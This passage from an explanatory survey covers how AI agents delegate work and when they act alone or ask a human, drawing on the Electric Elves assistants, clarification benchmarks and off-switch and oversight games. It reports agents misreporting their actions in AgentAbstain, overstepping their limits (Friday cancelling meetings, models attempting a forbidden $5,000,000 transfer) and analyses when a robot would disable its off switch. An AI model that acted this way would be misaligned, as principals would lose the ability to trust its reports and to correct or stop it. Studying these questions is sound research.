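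Both methods rely on the customer noticing that the work is missing. If the customer notices only half the time, the owner can often cheat without losing the customer. Without a deposit, *q* then has to be at least 80%. A false completion report therefore weakens reputation as well as the individual transaction. Whoever holds a deposit also needs evidence of the work, or will return the deposit to a contractor that has done nothing.

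LLM agents complicate reputation further. An owner can switch models while keeping the agent's name, so the agent's good record may have been earned by a model it no longer uses. A badly behaved agent can return under a new name if registration takes little money or effort. In Shi and colleagues' ten-round games, repetition also did little to align the models, and early differences in payoff persisted. Reputation is more likely to influence an owner, who can compare profits and replace the model, than an agent that sees only a few rounds of play.

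### Contracts that limit an agent's actions

Some recent proposals use the word "contract" for a formal limit on what an agent may do. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) argues that agents need contracts where earlier software had protocols, because an agent works out its actions as it goes.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. For an action *a* from the available actions *A*, the envelope under a set of contracts *K* is:

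D(K) = { a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a) }

An action must satisfy all four conditions: semantic (σ), evidentiary (ε), procedural (π) and institutional (ι). For Yue's inbox, they might require that she meant the agent to delete a message, that the agent has evidence she doesn't need it, that she has confirmed the deletion, and that the agent has authority over the account. Without her confirmation, the deletion would fall outside the envelope, however confident the agent was about the other three conditions.

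Software can check a confirmation directly, but it often has to infer what someone meant from their words. *Toward a Science of Intent* therefore also defines a probabilistic version, in which more severe actions require greater confidence that all four conditions hold. If the conditions are independent and an agent is 90% sure of each, it is 66% sure of all four. That might be enough to label an email but not to delete one. The calculation needs reliable confidence estimates, and the models bidding on software repairs in Fradkin and Krishnan's study often failed to give them.

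An envelope replaces the prohibitions in a commitment, such as a promise not to delete anything without permission, but it doesn't oblige an agent to finish its work. An agent that abandons the hotel booking on Tuesday stays within its envelope, so the planner would still need a lease or a deadline to detect that the work had stopped.

### Where agents can do without commitments

All these mechanisms take effort to build, and some tasks don't need them. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor at Stanford and co-founder of AI21 Labs, told Goldman that current agents work best on simple, low-stakes tasks. His example was an agent that reads 10,000 websites overnight and picks out interesting information. If a subagent abandons 200 of the sites, the user loses very little, and the orchestrator can send another subagent.

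Smith's contract net dealt with failed contractors this way, and it can require few extra attempts. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If the steps are independent and nobody checks them, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%. If software can detect each failure at once and repeat the step, the task takes an average of 20 / 0.95, or about 21, attempts, and a promise from the agent to be careful would improve that very little.

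The calculation depends on checks being easy and failures having no lasting effects. Tomašev and colleagues include both properties in their description of a task. They argue that a delegator needs less trust when it can verify the result, as with a mathematical proof, and stricter limits when the effects can't be undone. One job can contain both reversible and irreversible steps. An agent can discard a draft email but can't undo sending it to someone outside the company, so a designer may leave the drafting to agents with no commitments and still need firm rules for sending.

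Agents with a shared goal have no reason to cheat, so they can usually do without penalties and deposits. But they can still duplicate each other's work, as the two booking agents did. They need a way to learn who has taken a task and whether that agent is still working on it, unless duplicating work uses fewer resources than keeping track.

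## Deciding when to act and when to ask

Before an agent takes a step that it can't undo, such as sending an email to a customer, it can stop and ask its principal. This lets the principal catch mistakes before they happen, but an agent that always asks saves the principal very little work. How sure an agent should be before it acts alone depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much trouble a question would cause.

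### The basic rule

Suppose a right action gains *G*, a wrong one loses *L*, and asking costs *c*, mainly in the person's time. The agent's intended action has a probability *p* of being right, and the person always chooses correctly when asked. The two options are then worth:

Act alone: pG − (1 − p)L

Ask first: G − c

Acting alone is better when:

p > 1 − c / (G + L)

Suppose that booking the right hotel gains 10, booking the wrong one loses 90 because the hotel gives no refunds, and asking first subtracts 2. The agent should book alone only if it is more than 98% sure. At 95%, acting alone is worth 5 and asking is worth 8. If the agent could cancel a wrong booking at a loss of only 10, the threshold would fall to 90%.

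If the person being asked errs with probability *e*, the threshold for acting without asking becomes 1 − *e* − *c*/(*G* + *L*). An error rate of 5% lowers the threshold from 98% to 93%. An agent that is 95% sure should then act without asking, because asking is worth only 3.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for LLM agents. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies it to a small model that can hand a problem to a larger one partway through an answer. The small model should hand over more readily when the larger one is reliable and when it still has a lot of work left to do. Shaikh assumes that the larger model's chance of success doesn't depend on what the small one has seen so far, although a problem that one model fails to solve will often be harder for the other too.

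An agent can also look for more evidence before it chooses. Suppose it is 90% sure of the hotel, and at that confidence acting is worth 0 and asking is worth 8. Checking the traveller's past bookings would raise its confidence to 99% nine times in ten and lower it to 9% otherwise. Its average confidence would still be 90%, but it could act alone in the first case, for a value of 9, and ask in the second, for a value of 8. The expected value is 8.9, which is 0.9 more than asking immediately, so the search is worthwhile if it reduces the value by less than 0.9.

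The rule assumes that the agent wants what its principal wants, so agents with interests of their own need a different analysis. The rule also leaves out the option of doing nothing.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, from the late 1990s, included the option of asking the user. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had open, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and could open the calendar with a draft appointment.

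Suppose opening the calendar has a utility of 10 if the user wants it and −5 if not. Asking has a utility of 8 if the user wants the calendar and −2 if not, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the calendar is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 60%, and open the calendar if it is above 60%. If the user is concentrating on other work, opening an unwanted window might have a utility of −10 instead of −5, which would raise the upper threshold to 80%.

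LookOut's estimates came from a classifier that Horvitz first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Users could change the values assigned to the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. The program also made wrong guesses less disruptive. If it couldn't identify a day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, and if the user ignored its question, it withdrew. It waited longer for an answer when it estimated a higher probability that the user wanted help.

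LookOut could give up when a question went unanswered, because this did little harm. An agent that arranges a meeting for several people can't give up, because the others will be waiting.

### When the person may not answer

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) have the agent plan a sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. For example, H(5)A means that the agent gives the human five minutes to decide and then decides for itself. A strategy can also include a step D, such as postponing a meeting, that allows more time for the decision but usually has a drawback. Under HDA, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting if it gets no answer, and finally makes the decision itself.

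To compare strategies, the agent needs to know how good each party's decision would be, how soon the person is likely to answer, and how much value is lost by waiting and by a postponement. Suppose the person's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 5. If the person takes five minutes on average to answer and is equally likely to answer in any minute, each further minute of waiting gains about 5 × 1/5, or 1. If she takes an hour on average, it gains about 0.08. If each minute of waiting also loses 0.5, an agent that has asked should keep waiting when the average is five minutes and decide for itself when the average is an hour.

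While both rates stay constant, waiting is as worthwhile after an hour as at the start, so the agent should leave the decision with the person indefinitely. But the harm from each further minute of delay usually grows, for example as people gather in the meeting room. The agent should take the decision back once that harm exceeds the gain from waiting, which is 1 a minute in the first case.

Postponing helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high. A person who is unlikely to answer probably won't use the extra time, and one who answers quickly doesn't need it. Scerri and colleagues prove that no number of postponements is best in every setting.

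### The Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues developed these strategies after an earlier method failed in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants used in their own office at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each researcher had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk and order lunch. The assistants coordinated through STEAM, the teamwork system Tambe had first used for simulated helicopter pilots.

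The first version of Friday learned from its user's answers. One decision tree predicted what the user would choose, and a second predicted whether the user wanted Friday to make that kind of decision alone. When the second tree said to ask, Friday waited for an answer however long it took, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The developers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted on its own prediction. In daily use this led to four serious mistakes:

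- Friday cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give.

The learned rules did not account for how much harm a mistake would do. A short time limit for the user to respond makes sense when the agent's decision is nearly as good as the user's, but it is dangerous when the agent may cancel an important meeting.

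The developers replaced the decision trees with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations an agent may face, the actions it can take in each, and the probability and value of each result. A standard algorithm then finds the best action for every situation. The model for one meeting had 2,800 situations, which differed in factors such as the time, the user's location and whether the user had replied. Under one of the resulting plans, Friday asked the user, waited, and postponed the meeting by 15 minutes if the user still had not replied.

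Friday asked before cancelling a meeting because the model accounted for the harm of a wrong cancellation. It also made one long postponement instead of many short ones, and it could not postpone the same meeting more than three times. Users could add their own rules, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime or always asking in certain situations, and the algorithm found the best plan that obeyed them.

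Ten people used the new version between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes itself. None of the four mistakes recurred, and the remaining errors were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison within the developers' own research group, so it doesn't show how the system would have worked for people outside it. Some users disliked having their location shown on a web page, and some arrived early so that their assistants wouldn't postpone the meeting.

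Scerri and colleagues also calculated the value of simpler strategies. For a small meeting with the user in her office, deciding at once scored 14.8, and asking first and then deciding scored 41.9. Asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, partly because they assumed the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scored no higher than deciding at once, and adding a postponement roughly halved the value.

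The full Markov decision process wasn't always necessary. Friday also ran auctions to choose speakers for research meetings, and the costs and bidding patterns in these auctions changed little from week to week. A three-line program that gave the decision to the team leader and then took it back closed the auctions at nearly the same times as the full model.

### Setting the threshold from data

In Electric Elves, the developers estimated the quality of each party's decisions themselves. A designer who has records of past decisions can estimate it from those instead.

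Shaikh describes learning to defer as training a model together with its rule for passing cases to an expert. Training requires the right answer and the expert's answer for each past case. It penalizes the system for the model's mistakes on cases it keeps, and for the expert's time and mistakes on cases it passes on.

Suppose an agent that checks expense claims is right about 90% of both hotel bills and taxi receipts, while the human reviewer is right about 99% of hotel bills and 85% of taxi receipts. A wrong decision costs 100 more than a right one, and a review costs 2. Sending a hotel bill to the reviewer reduces the expected cost of a mistake from 10 to 1, which is worth more than the cost of the review. Sending a taxi receipt raises it from 10 to 15. A single threshold on the agent's confidence would treat both kinds of claim alike, but a learned rule can send only the hotel bills. Because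 the model and the rule are trained together, the model can also concentrate on taxi receipts. However, the rule depends on that reviewer and may be wrong for her replacement.

Conformal prediction uses past cases to decide when an agent has too many plausible options. It doesn't need a record of the human's answers. Suppose the agent has 99 past requests for which the right option is known, and its principal wants the right option to remain on the list at least 90% of the time:

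1. For each past request, the model scores every option, and the designer notes the score of the right one.
2. The designer sorts these 99 scores and takes the tenth lowest as the cutoff.
3. For a new request, the agent keeps every option that scores at least as high as the cutoff.
4. If one option is left, the agent acts on it. Otherwise it asks.

If the cutoff is 0.20 and the agent scores three hotels at 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, two are above the cutoff, so it asks. If the scores are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it books the first. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because the past cases show how low the right option tends to score. In KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, a robot used this method to decide when to ask for help. For example, a robot told to put a bowl in the microwave might find both a metal and a plastic one.

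The 90% guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the old ones, and it is an average over all requests. If the agent acts alone on half of them and all the misses fall in that half, it will be wrong on 20% of those requests. Conformal prediction also doesn't account for the cost of a mistake. A principal who would lose 90 from a wrong booking needs a stricter target than one who could cancel for a small fee.

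### Delegation envelopes

None of these thresholds covers authority. An agent that is 99.9% sure a payment is correct may still have no right to make it. *Toward a Science of Intent* accounts for authority by proposing a delegation envelope, the set of actions an agent may take without asking. The agent would act alone inside the envelope, ask at its edge, and either escalate the decision or not act outside it.

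*Toward a Science of Intent* gives the example of an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting has moved. The agent is authorized to hold a fare and draft a message to the employee. It may rebook without asking only if the new flight is domestic, is in the same cabin, and costs no more than 200 extra. If the extra cost is close to that limit, it asks first. It must escalate if the trip is international or the increase is above the limit.

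The response also depends on what is missing. If the request is unclear, the agent should ask the person who made it. If the travel policy it has found is out of date, it should look for the current one. If it lacks permission, it should ask somebody who can grant it. Asking the traveller about a fare above the limit is no use if only her manager can approve it.

The proposal has no experimental results and doesn't clearly define the edge of the envelope. The sample rules let the agent act alone at 200 and require it to escalate at 201, which leaves no range of fares for it to ask about. A designer would have to choose one, such as 180 to 200. The envelope also works only if the agent recognises that a case is near the edge or outside it.

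### Whether LLM agents ask when they should

An LLM agent can fail to ask when it should, or ask when it doesn't need to. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, using 300 programming and database tasks. They removed three to five important details from each task or made them unclear, such as how short a "quick" pit stop has to be. The agents had a tool for asking a human, but another language model answered the questions. It gave the missing detail if the question was about one of the gaps, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

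The results for the database tasks were:

| Model | Gaps it never asked about | Irrelevant questions | Tasks solved with full information | Tasks solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 44.7% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 45.7% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.4% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8% | 45.7% | 90.7% | 39.3% |

On the programming tasks, every model missed more than 60% of the gaps, and none solved more than 10% of the tasks when it had to ask. The scores fell so far partly because an agent had to find every gap to solve a task. An agent that finds each of four gaps with probability 0.61 would find all four only 14% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also chose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing or searching, whereas in ordinary work a sensible guess is often right.

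Most of the gaps became visible only once an agent had started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the description of a database task but not inspect the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A protocol that allows questions only at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps. The agent needs a way to pause midway, such as A2A's "input required" state.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, so the agent should carry out one and hold back from the other, either by refusing or by asking. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models acted correctly 80.6% of the time and held back correctly 59.1% of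 the time.

Under the basic rule, an agent should hold back more readily when a mistake would do more harm, but the models held back correctly less often in tasks that involved changing something (58.5%) than in those that asked only for information (61.8%). Agents often failed to hold back even when they had the evidence they needed. When the reason to stop appeared during the work, the agent had already received it from a tool in 74% of the failures. In 2.6% of the runs where it should have held back, the agent acted and then claimed that it hadn't, which would have misled a principal who read only the final message.

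Newer models ask clarifying questions more often, but not always about what the user left out. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored chat assistants on whether they asked clarifying questions. Twelve older models scored below 10%, while GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81%. Agents that operate a computer ask much less. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of information tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with the requirements.

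The answers could be unhelpful too. In *PersonaCUABench*, where a language model played the user, 9% of the answers contradicted the task. Agents that received a contradictory answer averaged 0.14, compared with 0.29 for the others. Four models did better on tasks where they had asked a question, and five did worse. The agents responded much more reliably to an explicit instruction. On tasks that involved taking an action, they checked with the user 78% of the time if the user had asked to review it first, and 16% of the time if told to go ahead.

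### Whether agents know their own chances

An agent needs to know *p* to apply the basic rule, but most LLM agents overestimate it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked models to judge finished attempts at 100 programming tasks. The GPT model predicted a 73% success rate when the true rate was 35%, Gemini predicted 77% when it was 22%, and Claude predicted 61% when it was 27%. When asked to look for faults, the models were still highly confident in 45% of the failed attempts, down from 72% with an ordinary review.

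*Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar gap during long tasks. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. Suppose a right action gains 10 points, a wrong one loses 10 and asking first deducts 5, so the threshold for acting alone is 75%. An agent that reports 77% confidence will act alone. If its real chance of success is 31%, acting loses 3.8 points on average, while asking would have gained 5.

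A designer could correct for this by lowering every estimate, but as in Fradkin and Krishnan's auctions, that doesn't help an agent tell which attempts will fail. If the agent is about as confident before a failure as before a success, every corrected estimate will be close to 31%, and it will ask every time.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated this problem from the problem of applying the rule. They gave eight mostly small or mid-sized models decisions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and told them how accurate a simple prediction would be. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass half of its decisions to a human. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two other models would have passed most decisions to a human even at perfect accuracy. A developer who replaces one model with another may therefore unintentionally change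 how often the agent asks.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju were able to correct these thresholds. When a mistake cost four times as much as asking, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking 65% of the time. This rose to 87% when they told it the costs and gave it more time to reason. They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work out the expected cost step by step. It then chose correctly almost every time, even on a type of decision absent from its training. A model can therefore learn the rule quite easily, but it still needs a reliable value of *p*. When they no longer told Qwen3.5-9B the accuracy, it made up figures and its score fell to about 84%.

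Training may also improve that value. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to state its confidence at every step and compares each statement with whether the attempt eventually succeeded. It reports that a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of the outcome. *Last Step Matters* found such early estimates weak, but it tested the estimates models give when asked, without this training. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) leaves the agent unchanged and adds a separate program that estimates its chance of success from the whole course of its work. A designer can build a program like this into the software that decides whether to let an action through, so the decision doesn't depend on the agent's own estimate.

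### Very large losses and many small ones

Better estimates don't help much when a mistake could be ruinous. If a wrong action loses 1,000,000, a right one gains 10 and asking loses 2, the agent should act alone only if its chance of being wrong is below two in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is that low, a tester would need about 1.5 million similar cases without an error. Asking a person who errs 5% of the time still leaves an expected loss of about 50,000, so it is better to leave the action undone until somebody has found a safer way to do it.

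For losses like these, a fixed limit is more dependable than a threshold. In Liu and colleagues' tests, three models tried to make a $5,000,000 bank transfer that they should not have attempted. The transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

Applying the rule to each small decision still gives the best total if the gains and losses add together. The harm from Friday's 50 postponements grew faster than that, because each one annoyed the participants more than the last. Mistakes may also share a cause. Suppose an agent makes 100 bookings and is 99% sure of each. If the errors are independent, it will make about one mistake. If every booking depends on the same reading of the travel policy, there is a 1% chance that all 100 are wrong. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a company that can absorb one bad booking may not be able to absorb 100.

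A principal can limit a whole sequence of actions as well as each step, as the developers of Electric Elves did when they capped the number of postponements. Software can keep a running total of an agent's spending and make it ask when the total reaches a limit, even if every purchase was small. *Toward a Science of Intent* adds that two steps may each be permitted but forbidden in combination. For example, a company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not approve a payment that she drafted herself. An agent that checks each step separately would let her do both for the same payment.

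## Who should decide: game models of deference

An agent can ask its principal and still ignore the answer, or avoid asking because it expects a refusal. Game theory analyses such choices by listing what each party can do, what it knows and what it gains from each outcome. Economists used it to study when a principal should let a better-informed agent decide. AI researchers later used it to study when an agent has its own reason to let a person overrule it.

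### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that is considering a single action. The robot wants whatever is best for a human, but it isn't sure what the action is worth to her. She knows the value, *U*. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch. Both parties then get *U*.
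- It can announce the action and wait. The human either allows it, and both get *U*, or switches the robot off, and both get 0.
- It can switch itself off, and both get 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10, or 6. The difference of 4 is the expected harm the human prevents.

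Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to wait, Δ, as the value of waiting minus the value of its next best choice. With a rational human it is:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The first term (6 in the example) is what waiting gains over switching off, and the second (4) is what it gains over acting at once. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm.

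The robot benefits from the off switch only because the human's choice depends on *U*. If lightning triggered the switch 10% of the time regardless of *U*, waiting would be worth 90% of 2, or 1.8, so the robot would do better to disable the switch.

A human who sometimes errs is somewhere between a rational human and lightning. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth:

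0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the action gains *G* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *L*, waiting is the best choice when:

e < min{ pG, (1 − p)L } / ( pG + (1 − p)L )

With the same stakes and *p* at 0.9, the limit falls to 0.1. A robot that is nearly sure of its action benefits from waiting only if the human is very reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool.

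Waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once, if the human allows every action, and 0 if she blocks every action. If she blocks half of the bad actions, she prevents an expected loss of 2, so waiting is better than acting at once only if she wrongly blocks fewer than a third of the good ones.

People may also err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this by letting the human allow an action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. If β is 5, she wrongly blocks an action worth 1 about 45% of the time and an action worth 10 about 12% of the time. When the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait becomes:

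Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and *P(C)* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has most reason to wait when it is uncertain and her decisions depend closely on the action's value. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) considered both the normal distribution and this pattern of errors unrealistic. They solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of errors, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

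### An agent that is wrongly certain

The argument for waiting fails if the robot is certain about *U*. A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − *e*) from waiting, so any chance of human error makes it act. This is true even if its certainty is unjustified.

Overconfidence short of certainty can have the same effect. When the stakes are +10 and −10, acting is worth 10 × (2*p* − 1) and waiting is worth 10 × (*p* − *e*). Suppose an agent is as overconfident as the GPT model in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (73% against a true rate of 35%) and the human errs 30% of the time. The agent would act because it would expect 4.6 from acting and 4.3 from waiting. At the true rate, acting is worth −3 and waiting is worth 0.5.

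Making an agent doubt everything is not a good way to make it defer. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it wait more readily but propose worse actions, and the loss in value was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also makes the human the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn about *U* and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that asking the human doesn't reduce the payoff. If each question reduced it by 5, waiting would be worth 1 in the first example and the robot would act.

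### Private information on both sides

The human in the off-switch game knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each party some information that the other lacks, while keeping their aims identical. In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files from a user's computer. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is a legacy or a modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

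| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she blocks it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she allows it. The expected value is 1.

The user and assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The four outcomes are then 3, −1, 0 and 5, and their average of 1.75 is higher than under any other arrangement. The assistant should therefore sometimes bypass even a perfectly rational user who shares its aims.

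If the assistant could tell the user the type of code, she would allow it only in the two good cases, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always wait. If she told the assistant her version instead, it could reach the same result without ever waiting. Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can make every decision without loss.

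Between these extremes, better information can reduce deference. In a variant of the example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and there are two types of code. If the user can see only the first digit, the assistant should always wait. If she can see the full number, then on version 1.0 she has to block whatever the assistant proposes, because one type of code would crash the computer. This would also block the type that works, so the assistant should run that type without asking. The expected value rises from 1 to 1.33, but the user makes fewer decisions. A channel that carries only a few messages can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct games in which one extra message for the assistant takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

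These results hold whether or not the user infers anything from the assistant's decision to wait. But if the user doesn't, giving them more information can leave both parties worse off.

A designer may still want the assistant to ask every time, even though this lowers the expected value from 1.75 to 1 in the first example. Garber and colleagues argue that the payoffs in such a model may not include everything the user cares about, so the choice with the highest payoff isn't always the one she should want.

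### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game covers one decision, and the human always considers the request. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that makes a series of decisions, too many for the human to examine them all. It adds a control layer to an existing agent without retraining it. At each step, the agent proposes an action. The control layer then chooses whether to *play* (go ahead) or *ask*, and at the same time the human chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. The proposed action goes ahead unless the control layer asks and the human oversees. In that case, the oversight process can approve the action, replace it or shut the agent down.

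The human can't stop an agent that plays instead of asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study when an agent would defer without external enforcement. An approval gate, by contrast, works whether or not the agent would choose to ask.

The model allows each party its own payoffs, but the main version gives both the same ones. They lose λ if an unsafe action goes ahead, *c*<sub>ask</sub> if the agent asks and *c*<sub>over</sub> if the human oversees. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, Overman and Bayati set these to 50, 0.1 and 0.1. Leaving aside a small charge for each step, the payoffs are:

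| Agent and human | Next step enters lava | Next step is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Play, trust | −50 | 0 |
| Play, oversee | −50.1 | −0.1 |
| Ask, trust | −50.1 | −0.1 |
| Ask, oversee | −0.2 | −0.2 |

In the best plan, the agent asks and the human oversees at the edge of the lava, and elsewhere the agent plays and the human trusts. Overman and Bayati prove that, if any safe plan exists, the safe plan with the least oversight is stable, because neither party can raise the payoff alone without making the plan unsafe. But the table also contains a worse stable outcome. If the agent plays and the human trusts at the edge of the lava, the payoff is −50, and it falls to −50.1 if only one of them changes. A learning process that stops when neither party can gain by changing alone could therefore stop at this outcome. Both parties have to try asking and overseeing at the same time to discover that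 the combination is better.

### When more autonomy cannot harm the human

Overman and Bayati's central theorem also applies to some games in which the payoffs differ. It has two conditions. The game must be a Markov potential game, which means that a single shared function, Φ, tracks what either party gains by changing its own behaviour. Each party's total value then splits into two parts:

V<sub>agent</sub> = Φ + D<sub>agent</sub>

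V<sub>human</sub> = Φ + D<sub>human</sub>

*D*<sub>agent</sub> depends only on the human's behaviour, and *D*<sub>human</sub> only on the agent's. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that *D*<sub>human</sub> does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing.

Suppose the agent gains 3 by playing at some step where it used to ask, while the human's behaviour stays the same. *D*<sub>agent</sub> can't have changed, so Φ has risen by 3. The human also gains that 3, plus any change in *D*<sub>human</sub>, which is zero or more under the second condition. So if more autonomy benefits the agent, it can't harm the human. The second condition might not hold if the human learned something valuable from each question. *D*<sub>human</sub> might then fall by 5 when the questions stopped, and she would lose 2 overall.

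When both parties have the same payoffs, the theorem is trivially true, because whatever helps one helps the other. Overman and Bayati also offer a case with different payoffs, in which oversight always means shutdown and being asked lowers only the human's payoff. But they assume that the proposed action is worth at least as much to the human as to the agent. This excludes an action worth +5 to the agent and −5 to the human, the kind of conflict a principal would worry about most.

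They also prove a weaker result for payoffs that are mostly shared. If each party's private share of the payoff is at most κ per step, and payoffs are discounted by a factor of γ per step, autonomy that benefits the agent can lower the human's value by at most 4κ / (1 − γ). In a second version of the lava experiment, each party's payoff included its own oversight penalties, and κ was 0.5. With γ at 0.99, the bound is 200, four times the penalty for entering lava, so it would not rule out serious harm.

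### What happened in the experiments

In the lava experiment, the original agent had learned an efficient route through a 10 × 12 grid before Overman and Bayati added three patches of lava across the route. The human could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, so oversight replaced a bad move with a random safe one. The agent and the human learned separately from the shared payoffs. Within 2,500 rounds of training, the share of violations fell from about 15% to zero, and by the end they were asking and overseeing at 28.2% of steps, down from about half. When the human's penalty for overseeing was ten times the agent's penalty for asking, there were still no violations, but the agent asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%.

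A second experiment used 144 office and household tasks from ToolEmu, a set of test scenarios for agents that use tools. In one, a user hosting a party asks the agent to give her guests access to a smart lock from 8 pm. She doesn't say which invitation email she means or when the access should end. Never asking scores −32 on average, because of likely penalties at both points, and asking at every step scores about −18. Asking only at the two risky points scores between 10 and 13 by the same accounting. (Overman and Bayati's figure of 21 seems to omit part of the checking costs and the chance that the task stops early.)

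Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned the roles of agent and overseer on 114 of the tasks. On the other 30 tasks, over ten training runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer checked 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

These rates show that two models can learn to coordinate their checks, but the conditions were favourable. The overseer was a language model, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a person would respond. Its checks always led to a safe result, unlike those of a fallible human. The descriptions of risky steps could also reveal the problem, for example by stating that the user had given no end time. The agents in Trinh and colleagues' tests had to find such gaps themselves and often missed them. Even before training, the models asked at about 85% of the risky steps, so much of what they learned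 was to stop asking at safe ones.

### Advice from an agent with different aims

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an artificial agent, unlike an employee, has no interests that inherently conflict with its principal's. A conflict can still arise because nobody can specify the right objective for every situation in advance. For example, if a company rewards an agent for finishing projects on time, the agent may prefer to buy more computing capacity than the company wants.

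Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied what a better-informed party will reveal to one who makes the decision. Suppose a project needs an amount θ of computing capacity, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the agent knows θ. If the company buys *y*, the losses are:

Company: (y − θ)²

Agent: (y − θ − b)²

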